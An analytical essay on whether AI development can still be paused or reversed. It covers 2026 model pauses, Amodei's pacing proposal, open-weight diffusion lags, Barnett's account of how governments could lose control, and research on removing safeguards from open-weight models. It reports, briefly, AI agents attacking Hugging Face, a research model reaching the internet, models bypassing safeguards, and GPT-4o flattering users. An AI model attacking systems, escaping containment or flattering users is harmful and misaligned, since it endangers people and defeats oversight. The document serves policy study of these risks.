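| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | Low use | OpenAI, as owner | About 2 weeks after notice | Permanent | Newer models | Has not ended |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak reported by Amazon | US Commerce Department, under export controls | Less than 2 weeks after Fable 5's release | 18 days | Anthropic's other models | Anthropic made security commitments |
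| OpenAI training, July–August 2026 | Hugging Face attack, and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI, by its own decision | Immediate for the riskiest work | 2 weeks for models due for release; until 28 August for the largest run | Products and smaller training runs | OpenAI judged its new safeguards adequate |
| Anthropic evaluations and training, from July 2026 | Break-ins at three organisations | Anthropic, by its own decision | Up to 3 months or so after the earliest break-in | Several weeks | Lower-risk training | Anthropic's own decision |
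| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Research model reached the internet | OpenAI, by its own decision | Same day, by OpenAI's count | 11 days | Work on less capable models | OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Poor results in internal tests | OpenAI, by its own decision | Before release | Shelved | GPT-6 Astra | Not a timed pause |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident; security and alignment work | Anthropic, by its own decision | Planned in advance | At least 6 weeks | Products and small-scale research | Still in force in December |

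The table allows a test of whether it is easier to act on the next model than on systems in wide use. Five of the nine cases concern models or training runs that weren't yet available to the public, and a sixth concerns two models that had only just been released. In the cases involving widely used products, Italy's block lasted four weeks in one country, and OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o lasted only days. The only permanent withdrawal came after nearly everyone had moved to a newer model from the same company. Whenever a widely used system was removed, users still had a close substitute.

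Italy acted within ten days against a product used worldwide, so starting a restriction was easy even after wide adoption. Keeping it in place may be harder. Comparing released products with unreleased models also mixes the age of a system with who stopped it. Developers decided all the pauses of unreleased models, and they have good reason to prefer a pause that customers won't notice. Governments might have met far more resistance if they had ordered those pauses against the companies' wishes.

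The other idea is that restrictions end within weeks. All six temporary restrictions that have finished did so, but six cases are too few to show that longer restrictions are rare. Even if the six were a random sample and 39 percent of all such restrictions lasted longer, there would still be a 5 percent chance that all six ended within weeks. Counting only finished cases also favours short restrictions, because long ones may still be running. Anthropic's delay, for example, could last past January. Tech Trenches adds a longer example from before June. According to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the company held Mythos back from February and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

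A restriction may be short because the problem was easy to fix, which would suggest that people understand AI and can still change it. It may also be short because it became too expensive or unpopular to keep, which would be a sign of entrenchment. GPT-4o's return in August 2025 looks like entrenchment, since it came back because users were attached to it. Italy's block looks more like a problem that was easy to fix, though the fix was modest and left the model unchanged. OpenAI's September pause is hard to classify because outsiders hadn't checked all the repairs before training resumed.

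These cases are also unrepresentative of what could be stopped. People mostly attempt a restriction when they expect it to work with tolerable consequences, and companies choose which of their own pauses to announce. No government in the table tried to withdraw a model that hospitals or banks had relied on daily for years, and no two developers agreed to stop together, so the table can't show how difficult or disruptive either would be. At best, it shows that at least one company or one determined government can stop one system for a few weeks.

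### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei thinks the whole industry can and should slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation (recursive self-improvement). He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He wants companies to give outside evaluators nearly as much access as employees have, developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

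Amodei's answer to the information problem is that extra time is more useful now, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thinks the 2023 proposal to pause AI made little sense because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about deception or loss of control. He writes that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument matches the case in Gan's model where it is better to wait before pausing because stronger models make safety research more productive. Amodei thinks a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger, but the delay at his own company so far is about a tenth of a year.

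The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes a law instead. Among other things, the law would let authorities block a model's training, internal use or release. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety and security research.

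How much such a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose researchers would work 1.5 times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a 90-day wait, they would get through work that would take 60 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. If the new model tripled their speed, they would lose 60 days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which is what Amodei wants. With a 1.5-times speed-up, Anthropic would have lost less than five days during its 14-day wait.

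Others in the industry had asked for something similar before him. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies, called for international action on the speed of development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified level of capability. This would require every developer in the jurisdiction to obey, and nothing in the table shows that such control is still possible.

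### Competitors and China

Amodei's rivals have mostly supported him with statements rather than by delaying their own models. Altman agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was postponing its next one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

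Some critics distrust a call for a slowdown that comes from Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that rules written around the leading companies would protect them from newcomers. Neither objection shows that slowing down is impossible. Karpf's objection is a reason for governments to set the pace, while Le Pogam worries about what they would do with that power. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Democratic congressman Greg Casar thinks Amodei's proposed law would be too weak, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

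Rivalry with China is a harder problem. Anthropic itself holds that democracies must lead in developing AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American developer matched Anthropic's six weeks and China kept its pace, they would lose about 12 to 23 percent of a lead of that size, and the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would use up all of it.

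Whether the United States could slow down and keep its lead depends mainly on whether China would slow down too. The AI Futures Project argues that it would, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adds that a model's quality depends mostly on computing power, where America has a large advantage, and that one country's advances soon reach the other through normal diffusion or theft. If Chinese developers depend that heavily on American advances, the United States could slow down alone for a good while and keep most of its lead. If they can make those advances themselves, the United States could slow down for a year or more only if China agreed to do the same or Washington was willing to fall behind.

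## What release and efficiency data show about whether each generation reopens the window

Most of the pauses in 2026 delayed one model for a few weeks. On the reopening view, such a delay can be useful because a new capability first appears in a few expensive models owned by a few companies. For some months, developers and governments can decide who may use it, and they can decide again when the next capability appears. How much of a fresh start this gives them depends on how many months they have and how much of the last generation is still around when the next one arrives.

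### Why a few companies get there first

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain that a model's performance depends on how much computation its developer can afford and how well the training methods use it. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, reaching a given level of performance costs less each year, which they call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect.

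Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a model to find flaws in banking software costs $1 billion today, and that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of four each year. A company with $70 million can afford it after two years, when the price is $62.5 million. A group of enthusiasts with $1 million can afford it after five. By then, a company that still spends $1 billion gets performance that would cost about $1 trillion today. Everyone eventually gets the old capability, but the biggest spender discovers new ones first.

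The access effect can be very large. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. At the frontier, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in April 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Pilz and colleagues point out several exceptions. If performance on a task has a ceiling, as it does for reading handwritten digits, smaller developers catch up and the leaders have nothing further to discover. A developer that tests its model poorly may learn about a dangerous capability only after the public has it. A developer that publishes its model's weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training.

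### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should use what she calls an adaptation buffer to prepare. This is the period between when people can clearly foresee what criminals or terrorists will be able to do with AI and when the necessary models are widely available.

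Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable models at any given time, whatever they can do, from policies aimed at one fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid. Rules for the most capable models can apply afresh to each generation, because training the best model remains expensive. Rules meant to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands have to cover more people and computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

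Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a new capability, or by forecasting it earlier and starting to prepare before any model has it. The preparations need not involve AI. Toner's examples include helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already called for more adaptation of this sort, because the spread of AI becomes harder to control as the number of developers grows.

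The buffer eases the information problem only for some effects. A restricted model shows what openly available models will probably do some months later, but much less about effects that depend on millions of people using AI for years. Toner also doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already released much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once. She is also less confident that adaptation would help if humans lost control of an AI system.

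### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026, Anthropic deliberately gave selected defenders a head start by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to them through a programme called Project Glasswing. The company describes the model as the first able to build sophisticated exploits (working attacks that use software flaws) on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper, written about five months after the announcement, also describes GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu with similarly strong abilities. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, so their judgement of a competitor deserves some caution, but the American government's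 testing centre had also assessed GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so the timing isn't in much doubt.

It is harder to say how much safer this made anyone. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a summary of a study of 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws when compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not take part, but only about 40 percent more when compared with 26 large firms from outside China. Anthropic also chose the participants, perhaps because they were good at finding flaws.

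A flaw stays dangerous until users receive the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers, so a defender who finds thousands of flaws during the buffer still has to get the fixes to users quickly.

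OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities instead of the whole model. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. Axios reported that month that OpenAI would limit the full capabilities to a small group of testers (*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). Other customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. This gave the public most of the benefits of a new generation while OpenAI kept control over the most dangerous abilities. The arrangement works only if the refusals hold up and nobody steals the weights.

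Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed what the restricted part could do, using Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards switched off, took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the newer model's median cost at $168 per run. The reopening view is about jumps like this between generations. The result doesn't prove that Astra could break into any well-defended company, since the network had no human defenders, some protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

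The timing is less encouraging. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI published the result on 1 December, almost three months after Astra's release. If open-weight models match Astra's hacking ability four to seven months after its release, defenders who first learned the details in December have one to four months to prepare. OpenAI had issued an earlier but less detailed warning in September.

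### How many months defenders get

Epoch AI estimates the diffusion lag by taking the best open-weight model available on each day, finding how long it had been since the overall frontier was at about the same level, and averaging the results. It put the average lag at about three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

Because benchmark scores are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a statistical test to decide whether an open-weight model has reached about the same level as an older frontier model. It redraws its benchmark results at random many times and recalculates every score. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the frontier model in at least 5 percent of these redraws. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November, scored 153.5. Under this rule, Kimi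 could count as having caught up with Gemini despite its lower score. If Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag for 2026 would be six months instead of four.

The true gap may also be longer, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, but the extra lead this gives them helps defenders only if a company shares the unreleased model with them or tells them what it can do.

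*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by AISI, covers only hacking. Models attempted 70 short tasks, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from the previous November, a lag of almost seven months. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated attacks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may be either bad at hacking or unable to follow a long plan.

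| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available each day, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI's hacking tests | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's hacking tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
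| Epoch AI's hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The last figure comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag grew from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of the hacking lag shrank by several months. Changing the statistical test moves Epoch AI's estimate by more than one month. A safer conclusion is that the lag has mostly been between three and ten months, and that defenders in 2026 could expect about half a year or less.

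When progress is fast, an open-weight model only four months behind the frontier can be much less capable. The American testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In tests by the evaluation company Vals, which Mediafax reported in November, an OpenAI model with restricted access completed about 81 percent of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73 percent. The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. But each attempt with DeepSeek cost $2–3, compared with $17–46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker could afford many more attempts.

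These lags also depend on companies continuing to publish weights. If they stopped, people who wanted such a model would have to wait until they could afford to train one, and how long that took would depend on algorithmic efficiency.

### How fast the required computation falls

A training run that now needs 100,000 chips would need 100 after a thousandfold fall in the required computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln r years. That is 6.3 years at 3x a year, 3.9 years at 6x, 2.5 years at 16x and 1.7 years at 60x.

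*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3x to 60x for published estimates. The 3x figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the initial training of language models from 2012 to 2023. The 16x and 60x figures come from Scher (2025), who studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included improvements made after initial training. Scher estimated how fast the minimum computation needed to train a model to each level of capability was falling. The median of those rates is 16x, and the average weighted by his judgement of how much each level should count is 60x. The 6x figure is an intermediate value, twice the lowest estimate.

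The estimates therefore cover different periods, count different kinds of improvement and combine the results differently. Catching up is also easier than being first, because a later developer can use published methods and train on a stronger model's answers. An estimate based on the cheapest models to reach an existing level of performance will include that advantage, which doesn't help anyone advance the frontier.

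In Epoch AI's data, the estimated rate of efficiency improvement depends heavily on which models are compared. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train in its March 2023 version and scored 126. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with about a sixth of the computation, which implies that the computation needed to reach a given score fell by at least 2.8x a year. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly an eleventh of the estimated computation, which would imply a rate above 100x a year. But this second pair is a poor basis for extrapolation, because Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 computation figure as speculative and OpenAI may not have trained the model efficiently.

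Cheaper hardware lowers training costs even at the lowest rate. If chips double the computation they provide per dollar every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report, and methods improve by 3x a year, the cost of a given capability falls by about 4.2x a year. A thousandfold fall in cost then takes 4.8 years instead of 6.3.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett argues that the opportunity to restrain AI is closing even though new models keep arriving. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Scher, whose efficiency estimate is the highest, works there too. In this paper, Barnett asks whether governments could still restrict frontier development if they later decided that its risks were unacceptable, but he doesn't argue for an immediate halt.

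Barnett's answer assumes a regime in which governments ban training above a compute threshold, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and restrict research that makes the threshold less effective. Countries would also check one another's compliance. He then lists 15 developments that could make this regime much harder or impossible, and rates how reversible each one is.

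| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to defeat chip monitoring |
| Training threshold | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer run-time computation | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | | |
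| Politics | | Public dependence and support; geopolitical change | Company influence; countries refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

These developments can reinforce one another. If governments lose track of chips, for example, better algorithms become more dangerous because the hidden chips can train more capable models. A catastrophically dangerous model also makes control harder, even if its developer never releases it. Training it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few, so governments would have to watch far more computers. Other countries would also struggle to verify that the developer had deleted every copy.

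Barnett counts a model as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help build a model that does, or could be modified for either purpose. He doesn't think existing models meet this broad definition. The three developments in the "dangerous models" row are therefore warnings about the future, whereas algorithms are already improving.

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, without probabilities or dates, and he says there may be no visible sign before a point of no return. Some developments are hard to reverse because researchers can't forget a published method and nobody can recall published weights. But how much a better algorithm matters depends on how large the improvement is. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3x a year, a government that relied on monitoring large data centres would have several years to adapt before a thousandfold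 fall, compared with less than two years at 60x.

His conclusions also depend on the policy. He says the monitoring matters less to governments that accept less assurance, such as those that rely on legal liability or companies' safety reports. If many people can train last year's model, a worldwide ban on a capability can't work, but a law requiring a developer to test its next model still can.

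Barnett lists the public dependence that worried Collingridge as one of the 15 developments, but rates it only as difficult to reverse. All five developments in his most serious category involve knowledge or models that exist and can spread. They could prevent control even if few people relied on AI, so low adoption is not good evidence that governments have plenty of time.

### What starts afresh with each generation

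Each new model gives its developer another chance to decide who may use it, for what purposes and with which safeguards. Anthropic made these choices for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI made them for Astra. Governments can influence such decisions too, as the American export order showed in June. But one company's restrictions would soon achieve little if another released the same capability freely. By October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's newest close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

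Open-weight developers can also undo it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* says that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for hacking risks but reportedly doesn't cover open ones. It also reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, so a rule that kept such models from everyone would also have deprived a defender of a tool it used.

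Training methods and published weights accumulate from one generation to the next. When a developer restricts its next model, attackers still have the last open-weight one, and they may be able to improve it with better software or more computing time. Each new model also reaches existing users through products and habits that are already in place.

Old chips also stay in use, but new ones soon make up most of the computing capacity. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If that continued, total capacity would double in about the same time. A rule for new chips only, such as Barnett's proposal that chips report their location, would cover about half of all capacity after nine months and three-quarters after 18. About 72 percent of the capacity shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so rules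 from a few governments could cover most of it. The older chips would remain a problem because better algorithms would let them train stronger models every year.

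## What experiments and past releases show about recalling open-weight models

Once a developer has published an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, a government cannot inspect or switch off every copy, as it still can with old chips if it knows where they are. The power problem usually grows slowly, as people come to depend on a technology, but a developer that publishes weights gives up most of its control on the first day, before anybody depends on the model.

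### What a developer gives up

People use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's computers, where the model stays. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this helps developers correct mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for all its users. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released four months later. People download that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and every copy works without OpenAI's help.

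Whoever holds a copy of an open-weight model also controls its safeguards. Developers of closed models filter requests and answers, check who their customers are and cut off those who break the rules. Someone running an open-weight model can leave the filters off or train the model further to change how it behaves. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

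Publishing weights can worsen the information problem, because the developer can no longer watch how people use the model and may not know what needs correcting. It can also ease the problem by letting independent researchers study the model directly, as they did with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that was close to the frontier when it came out.

### What happened after takedowns

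Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is a well-documented case of a publisher removing an open-weight model. Before its publisher, Runway, removed it, Stability AI had asked Hugging Face to take it down, claiming that Runway had leaked Stability AI's intellectual property. Stability AI later withdrew the request, according to Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* thread.

Runway removed the page itself around August 2024. The notices users posted give no reason. By 7 September a community account had put up a mirror. Comfy-Org, a group that makes software for running image models, also keeps a copy, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and notes that its main file is "hash-identical" to Runway's. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so matching hashes show that the files are the same. Another mirror, flishh's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was still online in August 2026.

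Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, the community mirror's page, showed a count of 3.77 million for the model in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The count normally means downloads over the past month. It doesn't measure users, because an automated system can download the same file thousands of times, while someone who saves it to a drive can use it for years without downloading it again. Still, millions of downloads a month show that the model was easy to get long after its publisher withdrew it. The fall of more than a third also suggests that interest can fade even when copies remain. The count for a companion model that edits parts of images fell from 3.31 million to 476,000.

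Nobody was trying to suppress Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the survival of its copies is weak evidence of how they would fare in a forced recall. Its licence lets people redistribute it, and Hugging Face, which hosted the original, also hosts the mirrors. A government order to the main hosting sites would probably have made the model harder to find, but it wouldn't have deleted the copies on people's own computers. Even if a recall deleted 99.9 percent of a million copies, a thousand would remain, and new users could copy the model from any of them.

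Civitai, a site for sharing image models, faced more determined resistance when it announced in May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. Users had made pornography with some of these models without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users could copy the model files, so they organised an effort to archive them, and 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. When OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, by contrast, users could complain but had no way to keep the model.

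### Irreversible release and irreversible harm

Not every harm from a published model is permanent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 will probably exist for as long as anyone wants it, but it is several generations behind newer image models, and for most purposes its continued existence does no harm.

The harm an open-weight model causes depends on what people can do with it and how well others can defend themselves. A model that is good at exploiting a particular software flaw becomes less dangerous once users install the fix, even though its weights haven't changed. Some harms are much harder to undo. Casper and colleagues note that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and nobody can undo the harm to a child whose likeness appears in it. If a model gave somebody decisive help with a biological weapon, a single use could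 be catastrophic before defences improved.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, society therefore has to correct problems by changing what surrounds the model rather than the model itself. This is manageable if society can make the kind of preparations Toner recommends quickly enough. Otherwise, the developer needs strong evidence before release.

### Testing the worst case

Developers usually test the model they plan to publish, which tells them little about what an attacker could turn it into. OpenAI tried to find this out for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could improve an existing model but couldn't build one like it from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained a version of gpt-oss that almost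 never refused a request, then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

OpenAI's researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below the "High" level of danger in its safety rules. In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1. It scored below o3 in hacking, and no model could break into the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached the High level in either field.

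This is good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, though OpenAI had an interest in the answer. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models. Wallace and colleagues found that extra training in hacking barely helped because the model was generally bad at long tasks. It managed its time poorly, had trouble using tools and gave up on promising approaches. Open-weight models have since become much better at such work, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits suggest, so an attacker might gain more from applying the same training to a 2026 model.

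Wallace and colleagues list other limitations. Their training data were fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also didn't modify the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The comparison also doesn't measure how dangerous any of the models would be in the hands of an attacker with better methods than OpenAI's.

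### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers add most safeguards after a model has learned what they want it to withhold. Safeguard training tends to hide that knowledge without removing it, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning such knowledge.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stricter filter removed about 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filter that used a second program to check suspicious documents took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on questions about dangerous biology, but about as well on unrelated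 subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training, where a step is one adjustment of the model's parameters. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

The computing for these attacks is cheap. Four of them took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which comes to about $136 if renting a chip costs $4 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle would be getting suitable training material. The collection they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. Filtering could therefore stop an amateur but only delay a well-funded group.

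Filtering training data doesn't fully protect against even amateurs. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, and none of the defences in the study withstood every combination of attacks. Filtering also works better for specialised facts than for general behaviour. For example, removing toxic text from training data doesn't reliably produce a model that refuses to write any. Hacking is especially difficult to filter because people who defend software need much of the same knowledge as those who attack it.

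The models in *Deep Ignorance* were far less capable than the open-weight models of 2026, and they were tested with multiple-choice questions. Later studies of biological models give mixed evidence about whether filtering would still work in more capable models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models trained on protein sequences, with viral proteins excluded. In larger models, filtering reduced virus-related abilities more and made them harder to restore, which is encouraging if the pattern holds for language models. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, still contained useful information about how dangerous viruses are, even though its developers had filtered its data. Models can apparently infer some of the excluded information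 from the remaining data.

Safeguards have also been hard to compare because researchers used different attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still concluded that existing off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail when people try the full range of modifications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that researchers don't know how well any of these safeguards work against real attackers.

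A developer can replace a failed safeguard in a closed model, but not in copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The safeguards in those copies have to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, so even a perfect score on today's tests would leave some doubt about whether they will hold.

### How much one release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and Bommasani, 2024) proposes judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning how much they increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. If a model gives instructions that anyone can find in a library, publishing it adds little danger.

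*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises Kapoor and Bommasani's six-step method for assessing the risk that releasing an open model adds. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and Bommasani found that most earlier studies of misuse had not clearly measured what open models added.

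The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its July 2024 report on open-weight models. It found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to monitor their risks and be ready to act. That was reasonable given the evidence, but it depends on the government noticing a dangerous capability before somebody releases a model that has it. Kapoor and Bommasani expected the answers to change as models and defences improved. In 2024 they gave automated searches for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, but somebody would need to redo that analysis after GLM-5.3.

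Marginal risk can also mislead when there are many releases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 70 on some test is dangerous and the best open-weight model scores 40. If each new release beats the previous one by 3 points, no release adds much, yet the tenth reaches 70. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem with their own method and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

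Comparing capabilities also leaves out the value of being able to change course. In the earlier worked example, deploying the same technology was worth 8 if withdrawal was free and 2 if it was impossible. Publishing a model's weights gives up most of that difference. But if another developer has already published an equally capable model, there is little left to give up, because people could still use that model if this one were withdrawn. The first release of a dangerous capability is therefore usually the decision that matters most, and the least cautious developer who has the capability can make that decision for everyone.

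Barnett fears that one such release could end governments' ability to restrain AI. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Authorities might be able to stop the weights spreading if a developer had shared them with only a few people, but not once thousands had downloaded them. This is a convincing argument that widely released weights can't be recalled. People might still be able to control the harm, depending on what the model can do, but society might not have time to adapt to the catastrophically dangerous models that Barnett has in mind.

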